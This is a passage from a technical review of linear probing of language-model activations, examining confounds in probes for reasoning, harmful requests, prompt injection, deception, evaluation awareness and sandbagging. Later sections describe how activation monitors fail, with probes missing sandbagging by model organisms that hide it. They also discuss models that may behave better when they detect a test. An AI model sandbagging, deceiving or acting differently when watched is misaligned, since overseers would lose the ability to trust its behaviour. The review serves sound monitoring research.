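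- The origin control gives all activations at the same position one random label, while keeping the overall share of recovering activations. If 20 reasoning texts each have a fifth token, all 20 activations at that token get the same label.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the activations at the same position, within each fold. If 6 of the 20 were recovering, 6 still are, but chance decides which.

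| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The probes score above the chance level of 0.5 on the origin control, so they can read something about position. But this matters only to the extent that position predicts the real labels. The within-position control tests that directly, and the probes score close to chance on it. Selectivity against this control averaged 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, and was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model.

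Individual tasks varied around these averages. On a task with multi-step arithmetic, Llama's probe had an AUROC of 0.879, but the within-position control reached about 0.70, so position could account for a good part of the result. On questions about causes, Qwen's probe scored only 0.524, close to chance, so its selectivity of 0.042 means little.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also applied each task's probe to the other 24 tasks, using only the within-position control. An origin control would fail in this test regardless of what the probe can read, because the random labels for positions in one task are unrelated to those in another. The within-position control probes scored 0.518 for Llama and 0.507 for Qwen on the other tasks, and the real probes scored higher by an average of 0.145 and 0.123, respectively. Researchers who test a probe on new templates or sources can't use an origin control either.

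These controls make position an unlikely explanation for most of the results, but they cover only position. The words at the recorded tokens also differ, and activations at digits might be recovering more often than those at commas. The within-position shuffle also mixes labels from different questions, so a probe that only distinguished easy questions from hard ones would do better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Shuffling labels within each question would test for this. A classifier trained on only the position number would also help, because a control probe has to infer position from activations and may do so badly.

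Another experiment in the study suggests that activations from the same question differ in a way that affects the model's answers. When the researchers turned the direct prompt's activation towards the average of a question's recovering activations, Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 80%. Turning it towards the average of the failed ones lowered accuracy to 9%. However, the probe doesn't necessarily rely on the same difference.

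### What control accuracy measures

Hewitt and Liang argued that only the probe itself can learn a control task, because the random labels are not in the model. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that this is only half right. Instead of training a classifier on activations, they put a trained sequence of vectors in front of the text and had GPT-2 itself produce the label. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

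| Model and method | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 |
| GPT-2, hidden-layer probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 |
| GPT-2, linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 |
| Random weights, prompting | 13.14% | 7.66% | 5.48 |
| Random weights, hidden-layer probe | 47.89% | 45.71% | 2.18 |
| Random weights, linear probe | 38.84% | 35.76% | 3.08 |

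Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on GPT-2 because it learned the random tags best. But it learned almost nothing from the model with random weights, where always guessing the most common tag would give 12.58% on the real task and 6.58% on the control. Its control accuracy dropped from 74.48% on GPT-2 to 7.66% on that model, so control accuracy doesn't depend only on the method's own capacity.

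The model contains the identities of the words, which a probe needs to apply the control labels, even though it doesn't contain the labels themselves. Control accuracy therefore depends both on how much the probe can memorise and on how easily it can identify words in that model and layer. This makes selectivity less useful for comparing models or layers, including the two layers of ELMo, but it makes control accuracy itself more relevant to lexical confounds, as in the results of Li and Subramani.

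#### Information instead of selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues object to the whole aim of finding a probe that is bad at memorising. They see probing as an estimate of mutual information, I(T; R), between the label T and the activation R. A probe's average uncertainty about the correct label, H_q(T | R), can never be lower than the true uncertainty H(T | R), so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

The better the probe, the closer this bound comes to the true value. On this view, the best choice is always the most accurate probe that can be trained, and there is no real distinction between a probe that reads a representation and one that learns the task. They also argue that memorising words is a legitimate part of knowing a language, and that control tasks don't resemble real ones. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag.

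The argument is valid for mutual information, but measuring mutual information tells us little about the model, because the sentence already contains all the information in its activations. Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude that probing research should instead examine how easily a probe can extract the information. The probe's capacity does matter for that question.

Their alternative to a control task is more useful against confounds. Like conditional probing, it keeps the real labels and measures the gain over a baseline, here a vector c(R) that depends only on the word type:

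G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

In the hotel example, the gain is zero, whereas selectivity on shuffled labels is at its maximum.

They compared multilingual BERT with fastText word vectors in eleven languages. Uncertainty about an English word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without a vector, 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so context added only 0.16 bits. BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in just five of the languages. It did better on grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but the gain was never much more than 12% of the initial uncertainty.

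Some of the estimated gains for parts of speech were negative, such as −0.13 bits in Turkish. A true gain cannot be negative, but these estimates were because real probes only approximate H(T | R) and H(T | c(R)). *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that control tasks suffer from a similar error. Either method is accurate when its two probes fit their data about equally well, which is hard to guarantee.

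#### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily a probe can learn the labels. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.0145 bits for p = 0.99. Bob also needs the probe, so a complicated probe adds to the total number of bits.

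In the online version of the method, Alice sends the labels in batches and never sends the probe. She sends a small first batch without compression, and she and the receiver both train the same probe on it. She uses this probe to encode the next batch, they retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. The total message is short if the probe learns the labels from few examples.

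Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment on ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. The online code was shorter for the real tags, as it should be, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. At layer 1, the lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. They also varied the size and depth of the probe. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags in 8 of 10 settings, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all 10.

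Description length therefore distinguishes a rule from memorised exceptions more reliably than selectivity does, and it doesn't require the researcher to tune the probe's size. But a lexical confound is a very simple rule, so it also gives a short description length. Suppose Alice sends the labels of 1,000 hotel reviews and uses 1 bit for each of the first 20. If those labels are enough for the probe to find "breakfast" and give every later label a probability of 0.99, the other 980 labels take 14 bits. The total is 34 bits instead of 1,000, and a probe that had to learn many ways of expressing approval would probably need more than 34.

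## Testing a trained probe on prompts whose wording and meaning disagree

Text-only baselines and control tasks both involve training another classifier. A more direct test runs the original probe on prompts whose wording matches one label and whose meaning matches the other. Choo and colleagues did this with their misleading requests.

### Two edits and two error rates

The researcher first freezes the probe, including its layer, weights and threshold, and then edits the prompts in two ways. The first edit changes the surface cue but keeps the concept. In the hotel example, "Lovely breakfast and kind staff" becomes "Lovely room and kind staff", which is still favourable. The probe's miss rate is the share of these reviews that it labels negative. The second edit changes the concept while keeping the surface cue, so the original review becomes "Awful breakfast and rude staff". The false-alarm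 rate is the share of these reviews that the probe still labels positive.

A probe that relies on the word "breakfast" has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, while a probe that detects approval has 0% for both. Researchers need both rates because a probe can have a low rate for one without detecting approval. For example, a probe that labels every unfamiliar review negative has no false alarms but misses every favourable review.

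Errors can also come from the threshold. If rewriting lowers every score by the same amount, the probe may miss all the favourable reviews while still ranking them above the unfavourable ones. The AUROC on the rewritten prompts is therefore worth reporting next to the two error rates.

A language model that rewrites prompts may change their meaning or add its own patterns of wording, so someone who hasn't seen the intended labels should label the rewrites again. Only held-out prompts are suitable for rewriting, because a rewritten training prompt shares most of its words with an example the probe has already learned to classify.

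Scrambling a prompt's text is an easy way to remove its meaning while keeping its surface features. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a probe for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material a model reads while working for someone else. The probe distinguished steps with a visible injection from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. Its AUROC fell to 0.489, about chance, when it had to distinguish real injections from scrambled controls. The scrambled controls had a higher average score (0.997) than the real injections (0.966).

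For probes meant for practical use, researchers can also collect harmless prompts that look harmful. The datasets in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* include harmless cybersecurity requests that resemble attacks, such as one to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. They also include long conversations that seem to build up to an attack but never become malicious.

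### Harmful requests

*False Sense of Security* applied such tests to probes that detect harmful requests from the last token's activation in the last layer. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different public collections. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that uses only how often words and short phrases occur in each class, was 84 to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%.

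The probes did far worse on harmful prompts from other collections. After training on the harmless collection Alpaca and the harmful collection BeaverTailsEval, probes on seven models flagged only 10.5 to 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 12.1 to 43.4% of those in AdvBench. With ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful training collection, they flagged at most 7.5% of HarmBench and 15.2% of AdvBench. They also wrongly flagged 5 to 21% of the prompts in Dolly, a harmless collection not used in training.

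Sentence type may explain some of this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench are mostly instructions. A probe could separate its two training collections by this difference alone, and would then label harmful instructions harmless. But the probes also labelled most of Dolly harmless, even though it contains many questions, so sentence type can't be the whole explanation.

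#### Harmless rewrites

For the next test, the probes had harmful training prompts from the same collection as the test prompts. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words in each harmful prompt and kept its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". It then paraphrased these harmless rewrites to change their sentence patterns as well. With Alpaca as the harmless training set, the probes labelled the following shares correctly:

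| Harmful collection | Model | Harmful originals | Harmless rewrites | Paraphrased rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| AdvBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| AdvBench | Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| HarmBench | Gemma 3 4B | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| HarmBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| HarmBench | Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

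The Gemma probe wrongly labelled 75.6% of the harmless AdvBench rewrites as harmful. Across all 24 combinations of model and training data, this false-alarm rate ranged from 63% to 92%. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the support vector machine used for the main results. The rewrites no longer contained the dangerous words, so the probes must have responded to something else the rewrites share with the originals, such as the way they phrase a request.

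*False Sense of Security* takes the recovery after paraphrasing as confirmation that the probes depend on these sentence patterns. However, the same recovery would occur if the probes labelled as harmless any prompt that did not closely resemble the harmful collection they were trained on, and the results on unseen collections suggest that they often do. Distinguishing the two explanations would require paraphrasing the harmful originals as well and counting how many the probes still caught. The paper paraphrased only the harmless rewrites, so its test measures the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate.

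The rewriting instructions also called for replacements that look or sound like the original word, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some rewrites are therefore sentences that no user would write, so a false alarm on them matters less in practice than one on a natural request.

The harmless prompts in XSTest, such as one about killing a Python process, are natural, and the probes flagged 40 to 80% of them. The paper attributes these errors to trigger words. Those are probably part of the cause, but a request that begins "How to kill" also shares the form of "How to make a bomb". Testing the probes on ordinary how-to questions without alarming words would show how many of the false alarms come from the form alone.

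#### Results by layer

A further comparison used Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval for training and AdvBench as the unseen collection:

| Model | First layer: same collections | First layer: AdvBench | Last layer: same collections | Last layer: AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 94.2% | 24.0% | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 97.9% | 23.3% | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 97.1% | 32.5% | 99.6% | 43.4% |

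Probes on the first layer, where the model has done almost no processing, were right at least 94% of the time on the familiar collections, which agrees with the naive Bayes result. The remaining layers added 10 to 18 points on AdvBench, so the later activations contain something that transfers better. The last-layer probes still missed more than half of the harmful prompts.

### Whether to blame the probe or the training set

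When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the three models in these tables answered correctly for 99.8 to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca and Dolly and 96.5 to 99.8% of those in AdvBench and HarmBench. *False Sense of Security* concludes that the models understand harmfulness but the probes do not use this understanding.

The evidence does not fully support the first half of this conclusion. The models judged only the original prompts, most of which naive Bayes can also classify, so they could also have relied on trigger words. Their judgements did hold across four collections without any training, unlike the probes'. But showing whether the models judge by meaning would require testing them on the harmless rewrites and XSTest.

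The models' answers do show that nothing is wrong with linear classifiers in general. A model answers "Yes" rather than "No" when

(u_Yes − u_No) · h > 0

where h is the last token's final activation and u_Yes and u_No are the weights with which the model scores the two words. (Final normalisation multiplies this score by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign, and the fixed weights can absorb the rest.) This is a linear probe with a threshold of zero, and it is nearly perfect on prompts that the trained probes got badly wrong. It has an advantage, though, because its activation comes from a prompt that asks about harm.

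In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested whether such a question also helps a trained probe. In three models, they trained linear probes on all but one of 13 collections and tested them on the one left out. Following each request with an instruction to classify it as malicious or benign raised AUROC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and collection, with average gains per model of up to about 4 points. In Llama and Gemma, an instruction to sort requests into classes named "A" and "B" worked about as well, so the gain probably did not come from making the model assess harm. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness.

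Their baseline may be more relevant here. The Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench without any instruction. That looks far better than a catch rate of 7.5 or 29%, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. More varied training data and the absence of a fixed threshold could each explain part of the difference.

#### Changing only the training data

Kale and Vishwanath (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. They studied AI agents that read emails, files and web pages in four simulated applications, such as banking and travel booking. The usual training data contrast the moment just after the agent reads an injection with other moments in the same attacked conversations. A classifier given only seven numbers about the position in the conversation and the length of the texts separated the two kinds of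 moments with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98.

Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with other versions of the same moment. In one version, the injection was missing. In another, a harmless notice about a rescheduled meeting stood in the attacker's format, including the signature. They also replaced the injection with a harmless instruction to a human reader, and in a final version kept the attacker's request but removed its formatting. They trained the same kind of logistic regression on the usual data and on data that also contained clean moments, harmless notices and plain-text attacks. These are the median shares that the probes flagged on six models:

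| What the agent has just read | Should the probe flag it? | Usual data, familiar applications | Added data, familiar applications | Usual data, new applications | Added data, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's request as plain text | Yes | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |
| The same material without an injection | No | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | No | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
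| Harmless instruction to a human reader | No | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |

In familiar applications, the additional training data removed most of the false alarms and caused almost no additional missed attacks. The model and the type of classifier stayed the same, so the original training set had caused most of the false alarms. No probe was trained on harmless instructions to human readers, yet the false alarm rate on them fell from 81% to 33%.

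In new applications, the same change lowered the false-alarm rate but raised the miss rate on plain-text attacks from 11% to 42%. Part of this increase came from the threshold, because all scores were lower there. The AUROC for these attacks against clean moments rose slightly, from 0.82 to 0.85. Reporting only the false-alarm rates would have made the new probe look better than it was.

Deception probes show a similar pattern. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with AUROCs above 0.96 on clean data fell sharply when the data changed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that changing only the style reduced Kumar's probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance, and that varying the style of the training data restored nearly perfect detection. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* examined individual directions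 in the activations. The directions that a probe weighted heavily seemed to encode surface features of its training source, while the ones that transferred to other data seemed to encode deception more abstractly.

#### When the representation itself changes

Better training data cannot help if the model doesn't represent the concept in the reworded prompts. A fixed probe fails in the same way whether the concept has become unreadable or is still readable along a different direction, so distinguishing the two cases requires training a new probe on the reworded prompts.

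In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained and tested new probes for each of several altered versions of true and false statements. They added typing errors, negated the statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from Star Wars, or translated them into French and Spanish. On simple statements in their original form, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. In all four model families, scores fell steadily as the wording became less predictable to the model. The same happened on questions that the model had answered correctly.

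Some of a probe's failure on unusual wording may therefore come from the model. But Haller and colleagues used edits that make text strange, and a request to kill a Python process is ordinary text. For harmful requests, the evidence mostly points to the training sets. These probes have normally been trained to separate one harmful collection from one harmless collection.

### Evaluation awareness

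Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. A model with this ability might behave better in tests than in ordinary use, so researchers have used probes to look for it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reported that such probes generalise across prompts and used them to argue that models may recognise many existing deception tests as tests.

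The usual training data contrast benchmark questions, which often have answer options, with free-form messages from real users, so format predicts the label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated format from purpose with a crossed design, which contains every combination of the two. Evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which contain multiple-choice questions and arithmetic problems. Free-form evaluation prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations. Ordinary user messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems to produce user messages in benchmark format.

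Devbunova trained logistic regression on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe saw only benchmark questions and original user messages, 1,076 of each, and the paired probe saw all four groups. At layer 24, they labelled the following shares as evaluation:

| Purpose | Format | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
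| Evaluation | Free-form | MuTual, opening line | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User message | Free-form | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User message | Benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe misclassified almost every prompt in the two groups it had not seen. It labelled 94.5% of the rewritten user messages as evaluation and missed every free-form evaluation prompt. Probes at other layers from 8 to 31 gave nearly the same results.

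Length is unlikely to explain the false alarms. The median benchmark question was originally 248 characters long and the median user message 113, but Devbunova selected user messages so that the two length distributions matched. Formal tone does not explain the false alarms either, because the probe labelled almost none of the user messages as evaluation when DeepSeek-V3 made them formal and impersonal but left them free-form. The false alarms therefore came from the structure of the rewritten prompts.

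The rewriting may have changed the concept as well, since a person might reasonably assume that a question with four lettered options is a test. Models seem to reason this way too. In Singh and Chaudhary (2026), *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, over 90% of the reasons stated by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters were based on formatting or artificial-looking details, while larger models also used context. A probe that tracks format might therefore track whether the model classifies a prompt as a test, but it would still not be evidence that the model can recognise a test without the format.

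#### What the paired probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept, since it labels only 7.2% of the rewritten messages as evaluation. However, each group has its own source or rewriting step, and the test prompts are a random 20% drawn from the same four groups, so the probe could have learned to recognise the groups instead.

A linear probe could do this easily, because with thousands of dimensions it can almost always split the average activations of four groups into any two pairs. If the prompts in each group lie close to their average, the probe will classify nearly all of them correctly, whichever two groups share a label. One can test this by training a probe on a meaningless pairing, with benchmark questions and original user messages in one class and MuTual lines and rewritten messages in the other. If that probe did as well as the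 paired probe, the paired probe's accuracy would not be evidence of a concept.

The MuTual result makes it seem likely that the probe recognises the source of a prompt. The MuTual prompts are opening lines from dialogues, without the rest of the dialogue or a question about it, so they give little indication that anyone is testing the model. Yet the paired probe labelled all of them as evaluation, and it's hard to see how it could have done so except by recognising the kind of text. Devbunova describes these prompts as an approximation, and they are also shorter than those in the other groups.

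The two groups of user messages also both come from ShareGPT, so a probe can classify them together by the topics that people bring to a chatbot. And unless the random split puts each message and its rewritten version in the same set, the probe may have been trained on the content of a test prompt.

DeepSeek-V3 introduced at least one clear artifact when it rewrote the messages, by filling in an answer in some of them. With these answers present, the standard probe labelled 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, it labelled 94 to 95% that way. An accidental detail of the rewriting had changed the result by at least 24 points, which shows how much a probe can depend on such details.

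Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks that were not among the training sources. Neither probe labelled any of them as evaluation. Devbunova treats this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors, but it also counts against the idea that the paired probe detects evaluation in general. However, a harmful request may give the model no sign of a test, in which case labelling none of the prompts as evaluation would be correct. A fairer test would use a new benchmark and a new collection of user messages, each in both formats, with a different model doing the rewriting.

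#### The same task in different frames

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, avoided differences between sources by using the same task text in every prompt. Only the surrounding words, or frame, indicated an evaluation or ordinary use. Noël paired each of six evaluation frames with each of six ordinary-use frames and computed a difference-of-means direction for each of the 36 pairs.

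The directions depended heavily on the frames. Two directions from the same pair of frames but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Directions from different pairs of frames had an average similarity of 0.3749. The choice of frames could also reverse a conclusion about model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and signal strength was 0.94 with one pair of frames and −0.82 with another, although both pairs announced the evaluation in the same words. Matching the task text removes one confound but leaves another in the frame, so researchers need to vary the frames too.

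Noël also examined the 400 prompts that other researchers commonly use to score these directions. A word-count classifier separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Directions that Noël built from shuffled labels, which carry no information about evaluation, reached 70 to 116% of the published scores, measured as the distance from an AUROC of 0.5 at the best layer. So a published score on these prompts can be well above chance even if the concept contributes nothing to it.

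### Removing the telltale text

A researcher can also delete the passages that reveal the label instead of rewriting the prompt. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, did this for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. The deleted text included system prompts that told the model how to behave and written reasoning in which the model mentioned the behaviour. Deleting it lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. These figures come from the ICML version and differ from those in earlier versions.

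A researcher can filter text out of the probe's input or delete it from the prompt. If the researcher only withholds the text's tokens from the probe, attention may already have carried information about it to other tokens, as with the honesty instructions in Bajwa and Poesio's experiment. Deleting the text from the prompt prevents this, but the model may no longer show the behaviour without the instruction.

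The study also used model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a particular behaviour. These produced the behaviour without mentioning it, so there was no telltale text to remove:

| Behaviour | AUROC without filtering | AUROC on model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

For sandbagging, the probe did no better than guessing. This is a serious problem for using it as a monitor, because monitoring activations would be most valuable when a model hides its behaviour. The activations may still contain signs of sandbagging. Training may produce the behaviour differently from an instruction, and a probe fitted to the model organisms themselves might find a different direction.

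### What a monitor adds to a text reader

If a classifier that reads the text does as well as a probe, the probe may still be useful because it needs little computation. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe only calculates a weighted sum. In the system that Kale and Vishwanath describe, a probe screens everything an agent reads and sends suspicious items to a slower language model for a second check. At the default threshold, a probe with the usual training sent on a median of 315,000 out of every million items, while Kale and Vishwanath's probe sent on 74,000. At one second per check, those would take about 88 hours and 21 hours.

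In familiar applications, a word-count classifier trained on the same improved data distinguished attacks from clean moments slightly better than the probe (AUROC 0.99 against 0.98) and flagged fewer harmless notices (4% against 11%). The probe caught more of the plain-text attacks (96% against 85%).

In new applications, which detector did better depended on how the threshold was set. When Kale and Vishwanath set it using normal traffic from the training applications, the probe caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent and the text classifier caught 38%. When they used traffic from the new application, the text classifier caught 87% and the probe caught 74%. The probe's advantage was therefore mainly that its threshold transferred better to new applications, which is useful to someone who can't collect data from each one.

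In preliminary experiments, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that activation probes detected harmful prompts better than three general language models, including GPT-4o mini, and better than smaller models built for moderation. One of the probes was linear and had only 5,377 parameters. But the probes were trained on labelled examples, while the general models received only an instruction. A probe can gain from such examples by learning patterns specific to a particular dataset.

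A monitor's measured performance also depends on the choice of harmless data. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* sets the threshold so that the probe flags at most 1% of neutral chats. The false alarm rate could be higher on honest conversations that resemble deception, and Kale and Vishwanath mention this probe as one that responds to deception-related conversations even when the model's answer is honest.

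*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measured how much monitors benefit from access to the original activations. A model answered a moral question after the user had hinted at a preferred answer, and a monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The monitors were small trained additions to the model, which are more flexible than linear probes. One monitor used the model's computations from the original conversation. Others used computations from the same model rereading the conversation paraphrased, as a single block of text, or after an additional system prompt.

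Across four models, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 with the original computations, 0.95 to 0.97 with those from rereading the exact text, and 0.87 to 0.91 with those from rereading a paraphrase. In all the experiments, the original computations beat the best alternative by at most 0.014. Anyone who could run the transcript through the same model again could therefore get most of what the monitor needed.

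The advantage was often larger on questions where a paraphrase changed the answer the model gave without the hint. All the monitors did worse on these questions because two versions with nearly the same meaning had different labels. A reader who understands only the meaning of a conversation is also least likely to succeed on them, so they are a better place than the full test set to look for information that only the activations provide.

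## When the confound and the concept overlap completely

Rewritten and crossed prompts are useful because they contain either the concept or the cue, but not both. If every positive prompt comes from one source and every negative prompt from another, the dataset has no such prompts. Some researchers then try to subtract the effect of the source from the activations or to intervene on the model, but neither method can separate the concept from the source with this data.

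### Two empty cells

The 2,000 hotel reviews fill only half of a table with four cells:

| | Guest houses | Airport hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 1,000 | 0 |
| Unfavourable | 0 | 1,000 |

Let y be 1 for a favourable review and 0 for an unfavourable one, and let s be 1 for a guest house and 0 for an airport hotel. Then y = s for every review. A probe or a significance test takes in the activations and a list of 2,000 labels. The list is the same whether the researcher calls it "opinion" or "website", so the result must be the same too.

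Suppose that one entry of the activation depends on both the opinion and the website:

h = c + a·y + b·s + noise

Since y = s, this reduces to h = c + (a + b)·y + noise. The reviews may show that a + b is 2, but not whether a = 2 and b = 0, so that the model represents only the opinion, or a = 0 and b = 2, so that it represents only the website. The two possibilities make different predictions only for the empty cells. An unfavourable guest-house review would have an average value of c in the first case and c + 2 in the second. In statistical terms, the data do not identify a and b.

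A text-only baseline can make one explanation more plausible, but it can't decide between them.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, treats this problem as a reason to refuse an analysis. Braun used probes to look for benchmark contamination, where a model saw the test questions during training. The probe compares suspect questions with reference questions that the model has supposedly never seen. Braun requires that, without contamination, someone reading only a question's text could do no better than guess which set it came from. Sets from different websites or periods do not meet this condition. Braun writes that no statistical machinery can repair a bad reference set, and therefore drew no conclusion from a comparison of texts from two periods.

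### Three benchmarks for three types of reasoning

Sahoo and colleagues examined whether Qwen3-14B has separate representations of deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. They used 250 logic problems from LogiQA 2.0 for deductive reasoning, 250 science questions from ARC-Challenge for inductive reasoning, and 250 items from αNLI, which ask for the better explanation of two observations, for abductive reasoning. Each benchmark therefore supplied all the examples of one reasoning type and none of the other two.

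The probe read the last token of each prompt. Its accuracy was near chance in the early layers, as expected before attention has brought information from the rest of the prompt to that token, and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. A probe for the benchmark had identical labels, so its 100% accuracy was the same result. Accuracy remained nearly perfect when the researchers kept only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four answer options.

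They then used residualisation, which subtracts from the activations whatever a regression can predict from known surface features. The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe each item by five numbers: three indicators for the benchmark (1 for the item's own benchmark and 0 for the other two), the number of answer options and the length of the model's response.
2. For each of the 5,120 entries of the layer-32 activation, fit a regression that predicts the entry from these five numbers. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.
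3. Subtract the prediction ĥ from the activation h, which leaves the residual r = h − ĥ.
4. Train new probes on the residuals.

The new probes were about 33.5% accurate for both the reasoning type and the benchmark, where guessing gives 33.3%. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

#### Why the new probes had to fail

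The benchmark indicators are the problem. Least squares makes the residuals add up to zero when each is multiplied by a given regressor. The LogiQA indicator is 1 for LogiQA items and 0 for all others, so

Σ r_i = 0, summed over the LogiQA items

The average residual is therefore zero for LogiQA and for the other two benchmarks. Since each reasoning type has its own benchmark, all three types now have the same average activation.

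*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that when all classes have the same mean, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores its input. The proof covers every convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimises. With such a loss, a classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean, so if all the means coincide, giving every input the prediction it makes at that mean works at least as well. The converse also holds, so a linear classifier can use any difference between the means.

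Suppose that one entry of the activation is 3.2 and 2.8 for two favourable guest-house reviews from one website, and 1.1 and 0.9 for two unfavourable airport-hotel reviews from another. Subtracting each website's average, 3 and 1, leaves residuals of 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. This removes the difference between the averages, whether it represented the opinion, the website or both.

The ridge penalty makes the removal slightly incomplete. With 250 items per benchmark and a common default penalty weight of 1, a regression on the indicators alone would leave 1/251 (about 0.4%) of each benchmark's difference from the overall average.

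The probes would thus have scored close to 33% even if Qwen3-14B represented the three types of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that regressing out the benchmark indicators may remove genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only the option count and response length. That would fairly test whether these two features explain the separation, but a probe that still succeeded could be using topic or vocabulary, which also differ between the benchmarks.

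Response length is a questionable regressor in any case, because the model writes its response after the point where the researchers recorded the activation. If deductive problems take longer to work through, the reasoning type partly determines the length, and subtracting the effect of length removes some of the concept.

#### Two other figures

The paper reports that a classifier that saw only the number of answer options scored 33.3%, and describes this as confirming that the feature is easy to exploit. But 33.3% is chance, and the feature should allow a score of 66.7%. Items with two options are always abductive, so a classifier can label all 250 correctly. It can label the 500 items with four options "deductive" and be right on 250 of them, for a total of 500 out of 750. A classifier that gives every item the same label would score 33.3%, so there may have been an error in recording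 the feature or fitting the classifier.

Sahoo and colleagues also matched each of the model's written answers to the most similar of three descriptions, one for each reasoning type. The match agreed with the intended type 42.5% of the time. They call this only marginally above the 33.3% expected by chance and conclude that the model uses a largely uniform strategy. But with 750 answers, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, so the result is more than five standard errors above chance. By the paper's own criterion, agreement significantly above chance indicates that the model adapts its strategy. However, the vocabulary of each benchmark could also have produced the agreement, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

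The study is right that a perfect score on these data is not evidence of distinct reasoning modes. Its title, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, claims more than the data support, because they cannot show whether the probe detects format or reasoning mode.

### When residualisation is informative

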